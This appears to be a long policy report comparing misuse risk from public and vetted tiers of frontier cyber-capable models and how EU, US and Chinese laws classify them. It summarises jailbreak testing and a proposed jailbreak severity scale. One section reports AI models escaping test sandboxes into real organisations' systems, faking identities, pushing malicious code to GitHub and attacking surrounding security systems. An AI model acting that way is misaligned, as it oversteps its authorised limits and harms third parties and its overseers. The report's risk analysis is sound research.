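Outside testing found a limit to these abilities. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers attacks on real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level, "Elite". Hostile users in any tier may therefore still be unable to carry out the most damaging attacks, at least without expert help.

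### How well the public safeguards hold

In the worked example, a public user's chance of getting dangerous help is 1%. Nobody has measured this number for a real public tier, but several tests give an idea of how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

Fable 5's classifiers never failed in cyber tests where nobody tried to evade them, but attackers will try, so adversarial tests are more useful. Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for breaking a system, and in more than 1,000 hours nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Other outside testers also failed to find one for long, multistep tasks, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. One of Anthropic's partners sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak methods, and it complied with none.

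These results suggest that an ordinary attacker who copies a jailbreak from the internet will usually fail. They are weaker evidence that a skilled attacker with months to spend would fail. In February 2026, before Fable 5 came out, AISI announced an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems of the time. AISI's progress against Fable 5 is also hard to interpret, because partial success in a short test could mean that full success was close or that the hard steps remained.

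OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate therefore fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. If hostile users' chance of success in the public tier fell by the same factor, so would public misuse, and the vetted tier would account for a larger share of the remaining misuse.

An attacker can try repeatedly, so their overall chance of success can differ from the 8.5% failure rate per request. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, however, and OpenAI has other defences beyond the model's refusals. An attacker also usually needs help with many steps, so one answered request may be of little use. Repeated attempts raise the risk, while the other defences and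 the need for many answers lower it, and the published figures are not enough to determine which of these factors matters most.

Anthropic tested its models with an automated attacker that had 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task and could start again or go back whenever the safeguards blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models. Most of the tasks were simple and unlike real attacks. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed against its production system on more complex and realistic tasks.

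### How bad is a given jailbreak?

How much the public tier adds to the sum depends heavily on what kind of jailbreak people find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes three kinds by how much they unblock. A minor jailbreak gets answers that the classifiers block only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of them.

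Anthropic deliberately built a precautionary zone into Fable 5's classifiers, which block many requests that are probably harmless so that someone who gets slightly past them still gains little that would help an attacker. Anthropic put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June in the minor category, including one found by Amazon researchers, and knew of no universal jailbreak at that date. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' method in more than 99% of cases but also flags ordinary coding work more often.

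Anthropic is drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria, each of which affects the risk sum.

| Criterion | What raises the score | Effect on the risk sum |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak gives help that other available tools cannot | More harm per success |
| Breadth | The same method works for many kinds of attack | More hostile users get help that suits their plans |
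| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try, with little skill | A higher chance that each hostile user succeeds |
| Discoverability | Anyone can find the method online | More hostile users have the method |

A jailbreak that scores high on all four would raise hostile users' success rate on the public tier from 1% towards 100%. In the worked example, which has 1,000 hostile users, that means up to 1,000 successes instead of 10. A narrow jailbreak that takes an expert weeks to make work might add only one or two. The number of known jailbreaks is therefore a poor measure of how safe a public tier is.

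The criteria are only a proposal, and the published outline does not explain how to combine the four scores. But they address a real gap, since governments and developers had no agreed standard for deciding when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on. A regulator applying a public-tier rule would need a similar standard to decide when a jailbreak changes what the public version "can do".

### How often do restricted models reach the wrong people?

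A permissive tier can fail in three ways. An approved user may turn hostile, an outsider may steal an approved user's account, or someone may bypass the approval process.

The best-documented case is of the last kind. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report that a few people in a private online chat group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group was still using the model about two weeks later. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. The company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

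Anthropic has confirmed an investigation but not every detail of the report. If the report is right, the number of approved users is too low a figure to use in the calculation, which should also count contractors and vendors who can reach the model.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access through the roughly 40 companies then in the programme, and that a leak was bound to happen. He also thought China must already have obtained the model, but his only evidence was how easy the breach seemed. If there were a handful of intruders and a few thousand legitimate users, roughly 1 user in 1,000 was an intruder, about twice the hostile share in the worked example. But one incident with uncertain numbers cannot establish a rate, and these intruders apparently attacked nobody.

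Stolen accounts are a danger because the thief gets the victim's approved access. OpenAI requires individual vetted users to use hardware security keys, which make a stolen password much harder to use but do not stop someone who takes over a computer where the owner is already signed in.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many vetted accounts attackers have stolen, or how many approved users have misused their access. The example's rate of 1 in 2,000 could be ten times too high or too low. As the earlier table shows, an error of that size is enough to change which tier contributes more.

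Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides some weak evidence about misuse by people with access to Mythos models. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These involved the less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except one case of distillation that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model.

This is what one would expect if the vetting and the public safeguards both worked. But by the end of August, Mythos Preview had existed for less than five months, and Fable 5 had been open to the public for about two months. The report also covers only selected notable cases that Anthropic detected, not all misuse, and the most careful attackers are the least likely to appear in it.

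### How many public users are hostile?

The hostile share of the public tier is no easier to estimate, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives one indication of scale. Three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The number of accounts is about 24 times the number of hostile users in the worked example's public tier.

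The comparison is loose, since three organisations ran all those accounts and aimed to copy the model, not to attack anyone's network. But it shows that a tier anyone can join can have many more accounts than users. One determined group can open thousands of accounts, which gives it many chances to find a jailbreak and makes losing any one account less of a setback.

Real-world attackers appear to be relying on tools other than vetted tiers. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency linked them to widely available hacking software combined with either cheap open models or access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and their tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker.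 In September, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, had noted that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that attacks had not risen comparably.

Illegal resellers complicate the calculation because one reseller's account may serve many hostile people. The NCSC does not establish which versions the resellers offered. If any reseller had a vetted account, its buyers would count as hostile users of the vetted tier, even though the developer would see only one approved customer.

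### Who gets caught, and what difference does the model make?

In the worked example, both tiers have the same chance of stopping an attacker who has already received help. Some defences apply equally to both tiers. For example, Anthropic keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models, including the public Fable models, for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread across many requests.

Other differences between the tiers could make either one safer. A vetted user has usually proved who they are, so a developer can trace misuse to a named person or company. However, writing exploits is suspicious in the public tier but routine in a vetted one, so a thief who behaves like a penetration tester may be hard to notice. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took more than 15 hours, though, so a developer that noticed a hijacked account within a few hours could have stopped a typical run before it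 finished.

The harm factor should include only the damage that the attacker could not have done without this model. If six of the ten successful attackers in the vetted tier could have done the same with a freely available model, that tier adds only four attacks. The same correction applies to the public tier.

Open-weight models therefore limit how long restrictions on a closed model stay useful. In July 2026 AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026, so if the newer pattern held, an open-weight model would match it between March and June 2027. The extra risk from any tier of GPT-6.2 Astra would then fall sharply, whatever its safeguards.

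That forecast could easily be too early. AISI cautioned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Its joint assessment with CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found that the open-weight Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models on cyber capability.

The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* treats the progress of frontier models as a reason for every organisation to reconsider its risks, even before copies of those models appear. Most organisations will never face an attacker with an official copy of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, but a test of that version gives early warning of what attackers may have later.

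### Risks that do not depend on the tier

Some dangers come from the model itself and would be almost the same if a developer closed every tier but one. Theft of the weights is the clearest example, because the thief can run the model without the classifiers and cheaply train away its refusals. What the thief can do with the model depends little on whether 40 organisations or 100 million people use it, though a developer that runs more copies in more data centres may have more places to protect.

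According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company encrypts saved copies of GPT-6 Astra and more strictly isolates the systems where it develops and runs the model. Neither measure would make sense for the vetted tier alone.

The risk from distillation depends only partly on the tier. Someone who trains a rival model on Fable's answers about ordinary programming gets none of the material that the classifiers block. But Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from its general skill with code, so a rival that copied that skill well enough might also gain some of the hacking ability. The rival would not have Fable's classifiers, and its makers could release it to anyone.

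The sum also leaves out harm that nobody intends. OpenAI says severe cyber harm could come from malicious users or from actions the model takes without authorisation. The second can happen with no hostile users, and a formula that multiplies by the hostile share would then count it as zero.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during or around security tests. Muncaster (2026) reported a fourth case in September, in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*.

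Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that AISI also had an incident during one of its tests in July, when Mythos 5 created false identities and submitted malicious code to GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Anthropic called the behaviour severe. Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. In most of the cases across the four companies, the models used basic means, such as exposed passwords.

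Evidence on whether newer models are better in this respect is mixed. OpenAI tested whether models stuck on very hard hacking tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. But AISI found in September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. Both results can be right because the tests measured different behaviour, and a model that behaves well in one setting may not do so in another.

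Including these accidents would add another term to the sum for each tier, combining the number of tasks the model carries out, the chance that it exceeds its instructions, the chance that nobody stops it, and the harm. The public tier has far more tasks, but a vetted security tier has more of the tasks in which a small overstep means breaking into somebody's real system. OpenAI monitors for unauthorised actions whenever outside customers let Astra use tools, so that defence does not depend on vetting.

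### The worst case and the expected total

Even with perfect figures, the answer would depend on whether a regulator cares more about average annual damage or the worst possible outcome. Suppose, with new invented numbers, that the public tier leads to 50 successful attacks a year that each do $2 million in damage, while the vetted tier brings a 1 in 20 chance each year of a single attack that does $1 billion in damage.

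| | Expected damage per year | Worst single attack |
|---|---|---|
| Public tier | $100 million | $2 million |
| Vetted tier | $50 million | $1 billion |

The public tier causes twice as much damage on average, but only the vetted tier could cause a disaster. A regulator concerned with the everyday cost of cybercrime would focus on the public tier, while one concerned with power cuts or a banking collapse would focus on the vetted tier, even though it causes no damage in most years.

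The worst case can also come from the public tier, because its safeguards may fail for everyone at once. In the original example, 1,000 hostile public users each had a 1% chance of success. That could mean about ten successes every year, or none in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 in the remaining year, when a universal jailbreak spreads. The average is ten a year in both cases, but the second is much harder to prepare for. The vetted tier has only ten hostile users, so it cannot have a year like that unless it grows or somebody resells its accounts.

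In such a year, the public version would behave much like the permissive one, but with 100 million users. Testing the permissive version would then give the best available estimate of what each attacker could do, at least if the versions differ only in their safeguards. The estimate would be just as good if the developer had never given anyone the permissive version. Closing the vetted tier would remove its ten hostile users but would not stop the 1,000 with a working jailbreak.

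## Which tier do laws in Europe, the US states and China look at?

The EU, California, New York and China do not designate AI models by their least restricted access tier. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on training compute, which hardly differs between versions of the same model. China's interim measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so they are the closest existing example of a rule based on the public tier.

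The laws also differ in what they regulate. The EU classifies models, California and New York apply separate tests to the model and its developer, and China regulates services. A developer that offers a permissive version only to forty vetted organisations can therefore have extensive duties in the EU and the two US states, but none under China's measures.

### How the EU decides that a model poses systemic risk

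Under the AI Act, developers of all general-purpose AI models (models that can competently do a wide range of tasks) have some duties, such as providing technical documentation. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against attackers.

Under *Article 51* of the Act, which the European Commission publishes online, a model is in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is also in the class if the Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

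The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the count includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data before release. A model that used 9 × 10^24 operations in its original training run and 2 × 10^24 in later training has a total of 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. In principle, extra training for a specialist version could push a model into the class.

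Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) advise developers to estimate the compute before the large training run begins, and to notify then if the estimate is over the threshold. The developer may not have decided by then which tiers to offer.

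### Can a developer point to its safeguards?

A developer may send arguments with its notification to show that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The most direct argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities despite the compute used to train it. The developer has to prove this, for example with benchmark results or, if training has not finished, with forecasts of them. The Commission expects the level of capability that counts as high-impact to rise as the most advanced models improve.

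In its guidelines, the European Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as grounds for leaving a model out of the class, because the model still poses risks that the developer must keep assessing and reducing. A developer with a well-guarded public version therefore cannot keep the model out by arguing that it is capable but safe. The developer can use the safeguards later to show that it is meeting its duty to assess and reduce the risks.

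The public version of Kestrel, the hypothetical model from earlier, completes 3 of 100 attack tasks, while the model without safeguards completes 90. The developer could hardly offer the 3 as proof of weak capabilities, since the low score comes from the safeguards. The guidelines do not directly discuss blocked benchmark tasks, but the Commission's position on safeguards would make little sense if safeguards could still affect classification through a test score. The EU's classification is therefore close to the underlying-model rule.

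A developer's duties continue while it contests the classification. If the Commission accepts the developer's arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

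### Where the number of users matters

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria the Commission must consider, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the list. Most of the criteria are about the model, such as its number of parameters, training data, compute, types of input and output, benchmark results and access to tools.

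The Commission must also consider how many registered end-users the model has and whether its reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market. The Act presumes such an impact once the developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU.

Suppose a model took 8 × 10^24 operations to train, so the compute presumption does not apply. Its public version has 15,000 business customers in the EU and its vetted version has 40. The presumption about reach applies to the model as a whole, but would not apply if the developer had released only the vetted version.

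The presumption settles only one criterion, so the Commission does not have to designate the model. The Commission can also designate a model with few users on the basis of equivalent capabilities alone. Still, the criterion counts against a least-restricted-tier rule, because wide use makes designation more likely and the most permissive version usually has the fewest users.

The Act includes reach in its concept of systemic risk as well as in its annex. Recital 110 describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities and reach. Recital 111 adds that future thresholds could take into account how a developer will place a model on the market and how many people it may affect. The Act lets the Commission amend the thresholds and add benchmarks, so the Commission could give access tiers more weight without asking lawmakers for a new kind of classification. As of late July 2026,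 the threshold in Article 51 was still 10^25 operations.

A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation under Annex XIII after six months, if it gives objective, detailed and new reasons. Closing the public tier might be such a reason if the Commission relied mainly on the model's reach. This procedure does not cover models that entered the class because of their compute, which closing a tier would not change.

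### Does a separately trained version count as another model?

The Commission interprets "model" broadly in its guidelines. A model begins with the large initial training run, and it remains the same model whatever the developer does to it afterwards, before or after release. The Commission chose this approach because developers keep modifying, compressing and merging models, which makes it hard to say where one ends and another begins.

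On this reading, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model because they share their weights. GPT-5.6-Cyber also appears to be the same model as GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI trained it further and sells it under another name. A developer therefore cannot put the dangerous version in a separate class that excludes the public version.

A customer who modifies the model becomes the legal provider of the modified version only if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the customer would have to use more than 10^26, which is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

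Few customers would cross the one-third threshold. A security firm could fine-tune a model to refuse less with far less compute. But the threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still find that such a change had significantly altered the risk. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a developer's interface, the Commission also considers who controls the weights in deciding whether the developer or the customer made the change.

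### When does a restricted release reach the EU market?

The duties for general-purpose models apply to developers that place a model on the EU market. This means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or for free. The Commission's examples include access through a programming interface, a cloud service or a copy on the customer's own machines. None of these examples requires a minimum number of customers or sign-up open to the public.

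A developer can therefore place a model on the EU market by offering a version to vetted European companies, even without a public tier. Kestrel would be in the systemic-risk class from its first release to those companies. If Kestrel's developer gave the expert version only to American organisations and offered nothing in Europe, it would not have placed the model on the EU market.

Products built on the model can change that. Suppose an American security company builds Kestrel into a scanning service and sells the service in Europe. The Commission would treat Kestrel as being on the EU market and its developer as the provider. If the developer had clearly excluded distribution and use in the EU, the security company would be Kestrel's provider instead. The same reasoning could apply to services that give customers only the findings of a permissive model and don't let them send it prompts.

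A developer might also sell the public version in Europe and keep the permissive one in the United States. The model would still be in the systemic-risk class, and under the Commission's broad definition the American version would be part of that model. The Code of Practice explains how to assess the risk from such versions for models already in the class.

### How the EU's Code of Practice treats versions

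Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary set of commitments. Its chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers that do not follow the Code have to show compliance in another way.

Under the chapter's glossary, one model can have many versions, which may differ in training, tools or safeguards. For risk assessment, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. That would cover Anthropic's latest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and any copy of the same model without safeguards inside the company.

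The Code thus does not choose one tier. Its list of possible sources of risk includes the release strategy, the number of business users and end-users, how easily someone can remove the safeguards, and the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors. Most of these correspond to factors in the earlier sum of expected misuse. The Code does not prescribe a formula, and developers may estimate risk in words, scores or numbers.

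Several commitments let outsiders see how the tiers differ. A central one is to send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

| Subject | What the developer commits to do | Effect on a model with tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Description of versions | List the versions on the market or in use, with their differences in safeguards and risk | The AI Office learns about vetted tiers |
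| Risk estimates | Compare the risk with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out | The AI Office can see how much safety depends on the safeguards |
| Outside testing after release | Give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards | Evaluators can test more than the public version |
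| Changes | Update the report if something materially weakens the case that the risks are acceptable | A new tier or a looser classifier may require a new assessment |

The commitment on outside testing applies separately to each systemic risk, so nobody has to rank Anthropic's cyber and biology versions against each other.

The matching version can be one that is not on sale. The Code gives the example of a "helpful-only" version, which a developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. A developer could therefore close every vetted tier and still have to let some evaluators test the model with almost no safeguards, though the developer may set stricter security rules for that access. The Code makes an exception for models at least as safe as an earlier model that has already passed an assessment.

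For that exception, the developer compares single versions of models instead of whole families. Differences in safeguards count in the comparison, so a public version could pass where a vetted version of the same model fails. Single versions are also compared for another exemption, which frees a developer from the security commitments if its model is less capable than one whose weights are already public. A public version with safeguards might look weaker than an open-weight rival while running on the same weights as a much stronger vetted version. Exempting the public version would then give the developer no real relief, since it would still have to protect those weights for the vetted version.

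### Is vetting a safeguard or a source of risk?

Samwald and colleagues list limited access for vetted users as an example of a safety measure. They describe a staged release, in which a developer starts with a few vetted users and expands access after watching how people use the model. Anthropic did something like this with Mythos Preview and then Fable 5.

When a trusted access programme gives vetted users a more permissive model than the guarded public version, it adds risk compared with offering only the public version, but vetting keeps that risk lower than if everyone had the permissive one. A developer that writes a Model Report should therefore count the vetting as a safeguard and the lifted restrictions as a change that may add risk.

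The rules on updates can cover such changes. A developer must complete a new full assessment before putting a deliberate change to a model on the market if the change materially undermines the developer's earlier reasons for calling the risk acceptable. The Code's examples include further training, new tools and new kinds of use. GPT-5.6-Cyber seems a strong candidate for a new assessment because it refuses far less than Sol. It is less clear whether the August update to Fable's biology classifiers would require one, because Anthropic kept the more dangerous subjects restricted.

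A serious jailbreak of the public version could undermine the safety case and require an updated report, but it would not reclassify the model, which is already in the systemic-risk class. A developer must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed. Kestrel's developer would therefore have to revisit the whole set of tiers regularly, even though the model would stay in the same class.

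The European Commission enforces full compliance with these duties, including through fines, from 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*. For the year before that, the AI Office had offered to work with companies that signed the Code but had not yet carried out every commitment. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but Fable, Mythos and the GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 families were released too late to qualify.

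The EU also amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission's edition of the Act marks the amended passages and shows no changes to Articles 51 and 52, so the tests for systemic risk, the right to contest and the six-month wait for reassessment remain the same.

### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed California's *SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The law covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. No agency has to designate a model, because the developer can tell from its own compute records whether the law applies.

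How many duties a developer has depends on a separate revenue test. ZwillGen, a law firm, describes "large frontier developers" as those with annual gross revenues above $500 million. They have to publish a safety framework and more information about catastrophic risk. The test covers the company's whole business, so a developer can count as large even if its vetted tier earns almost nothing.

A developer that deploys a frontier model must publish a transparency report. The report includes the release date, the intended uses and any generally applicable restrictions on use (DLA Piper, 2025). Large developers also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them. According to ZwillGen, a developer can meet the requirement with a system card, the kind of technical report that Anthropic and OpenAI already publish.

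Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it lets anyone outside the company use, change or copy it, or build it into another program. The definition does not mention the general public, so it covers a release to a few vetted companies. It excludes sharing the model mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate it. A company that uses an expert version to look for flaws in its own network is using the model rather than evaluating it, even if the developer calls the release a preview.

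Another California law, unlike the first, depends on public release. It requires developers to publish information about their training data when they make a generative AI system "publicly available to Californians". That duty would apply to Kestrel's public version, but probably not to a version that only forty approved organisations could use.

### When does a new tier need a new report in California?

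A developer also has to publish a report by the time it deploys a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model. SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", which matters for access tiers because a specialist model like GPT-5.6-Cyber could reasonably qualify. OpenAI trained it further, and its behaviour on offensive requests changed greatly.

It is less clear how the law treats a version with the classifiers switched off. The weights have not changed, so a developer could argue that it has not modified the model. A regulator could reply that users receive a version with a very different risk, which the report is supposed to describe. The law's emphasis on training compute supports the developer's reading, but its aim of informing the public about catastrophic risk supports the regulator's.

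The report may also reveal little about a vetted tier. Developers must disclose *generally applicable* restrictions, which may not include conditions in contracts with particular customers. For example, a report might state that the model blocks exploit writing without explaining that approved customers can have that restriction lifted. A large developer would find it harder to omit this from its risk summary if the permissive version accounted for much of the risk.

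California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the damage from a single incident, such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. In the earlier example, the vetted tier caused half as much damage per year as the public tier but could lead to one $1 billion attack. Under SB 53, a developer that looked only at average losses would pay too little attention to the vetted tier. But a cyberattack counts only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a person closely directed might fall outside the definition.

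Unreleased models can also fall under the law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, a developer's framework must assess catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. If a developer closed a vetted tier but kept using the permissive version in-house, the framework would therefore still have to cover that version.

The compute threshold leaves a larger gap. SB 53 would not cover a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, even if its least restricted version were better at hacking than every model above the threshold. The EU would presume that the same model poses systemic risk, because the EU threshold is ten times lower. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether lawmakers should update SB 53's definitions.

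### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act on 19 December 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so a developer that releases a model in December 2026 has no duties under it yet.

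The earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have used a threshold of 10^26 operations combined with compute costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The final law follows California on which models it covers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that lawmakers replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with one based on revenue.

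The change affects companies that spend heavily before they earn much. A start-up with $300 million in revenue could spend $150 million on a single training run. The cost test would have covered the company, but under a $500 million revenue test like California's, it would avoid the additional duties for large developers. The outcome would be the same whether the company released the model to everyone or only to vetted customers.

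The final Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. Releasing a model to a single vetted bank in New York could therefore be enough to meet that condition. Lawmakers replaced much of the Act's text with California's, so it probably has the same uncertainty about lightly modified versions. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act, so it could clarify how developers should report on different tiers. The office has more reason to do this than most regulators, because banks are among the companies that receive permissive cyber models.

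### China's interim measures

China regulates the service that users receive. The country's main internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services with six other government bodies on 10 July 2023. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023), the rules cover services such as ChatGPT that are provided to the public in mainland China. They do not cover research, or a company's own use of generative AI that it does not offer to the public.

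Article 1 of China's generative AI rules says they aim to promote the technology's healthy development while protecting national security, the public interest and people's legal rights (Digital Policy Alert's *China*, an unofficial translation). Public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. These duties do not depend on a compute threshold or on whether the model can attack a network or help make a weapon.

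China's measures therefore match only part of a public-tier rule. Both depend on what the public receives, but a public-tier rule would also depend on how dangerous the public version is, and it would add conditions to the vetted tiers. China's measures apply to a public chatbot because it is a public service, even if it is harmless, and they attach no conditions to a permissive version that the public cannot use.

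They also leave the word "public" undefined, which would make some trusted access programmes hard to classify. A version for forty named infrastructure companies is clearly not public, but the answer is less clear for a programme like Anthropic's Defense Access, which accepts applications from individuals with an ordinary paid plan. If thousands of strangers could join within two days, a regulator could reasonably treat the programme as a public service with an identity check.

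Since 2023, China has added labelling requirements for AI-generated content, which took effect in September 2025, and an article on AI in the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026. The article supports AI research and calls for stronger monitoring of risks, but it does not classify models by capability. Other Chinese laws on cybersecurity and data may still apply to a vetted service that falls outside the interim measures.

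### The same model under each law

Suppose Kestrel took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and its developer earns $2 billion a year. The developer releases the model in February 2027 in Europe, California, New York and mainland China. In one scenario, it offers both a public version and an expert version for forty vetted organisations. In the other, it offers only the expert version.

| Law | What the law classifies or regulates | Public and vetted versions | Vetted version only |
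|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The model | The whole model is in the systemic-risk class | Same result |
| SB 53 | The model by compute, the developer by revenue | Covered; the vetted version needs its own report if it is substantially modified | Covered; the report is due when the vetted customers get access |
| RAISE Act | The model by compute, the developer by revenue | Covered, with tests close to California's | Covered |
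| China's interim measures | The service | The public service is covered; the vetted version is not | Not covered |

Closing the expert version in the first scenario would not change Kestrel's status under any of the four laws, because its compute would stay the same in the EU, California and New York, and the public service would continue in China. Under a least-restricted-tier rule, closing that version could end the designation. Under current law, a developer cannot avoid designation by closing its most permissive tier, although doing so may reduce the work of assessing and reporting risks.

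The results depend much more on compute than on who can use the model.

| Training compute | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 operations | Presumed systemic risk | Covered |
| 8 × 10^25 operations | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered |
| 8 × 10^24 operations | Depends on capabilities or a Commission decision | Not covered |

The EU would have to look closely at Kestrel's actual abilities and users only at the lowest level. The Commission could find that the public version completes 3 attack tasks, the expert version 80 and the underlying model 90. It must consider benchmarks under Annex XIII, but the annex does not specify which version to test. The Commission's guidelines support using the underlying model's score, because they treat all versions as one model and do not accept safeguards as a reason to exclude a model. A developer could argue that the guidelines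 are not binding and that the Act also mentions reach, which is forty organisations for the expert version.

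## How has the US federal government treated models with two tiers?

Congress has not passed a law that places AI models in regulatory classes, as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 do. Federal policy consists of a June 2026 executive order and an unpublished framework for carrying it out. The order relies on a test of capability rather than on training compute, so a model's status could depend on which version the government tests. Also in June 2026, the government used export controls against both versions of Anthropic's newest model.

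### What Executive Order 14409 does

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials. The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify.

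This designation has much lighter consequences than the EU's. Officials had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can ask whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. The same section says that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

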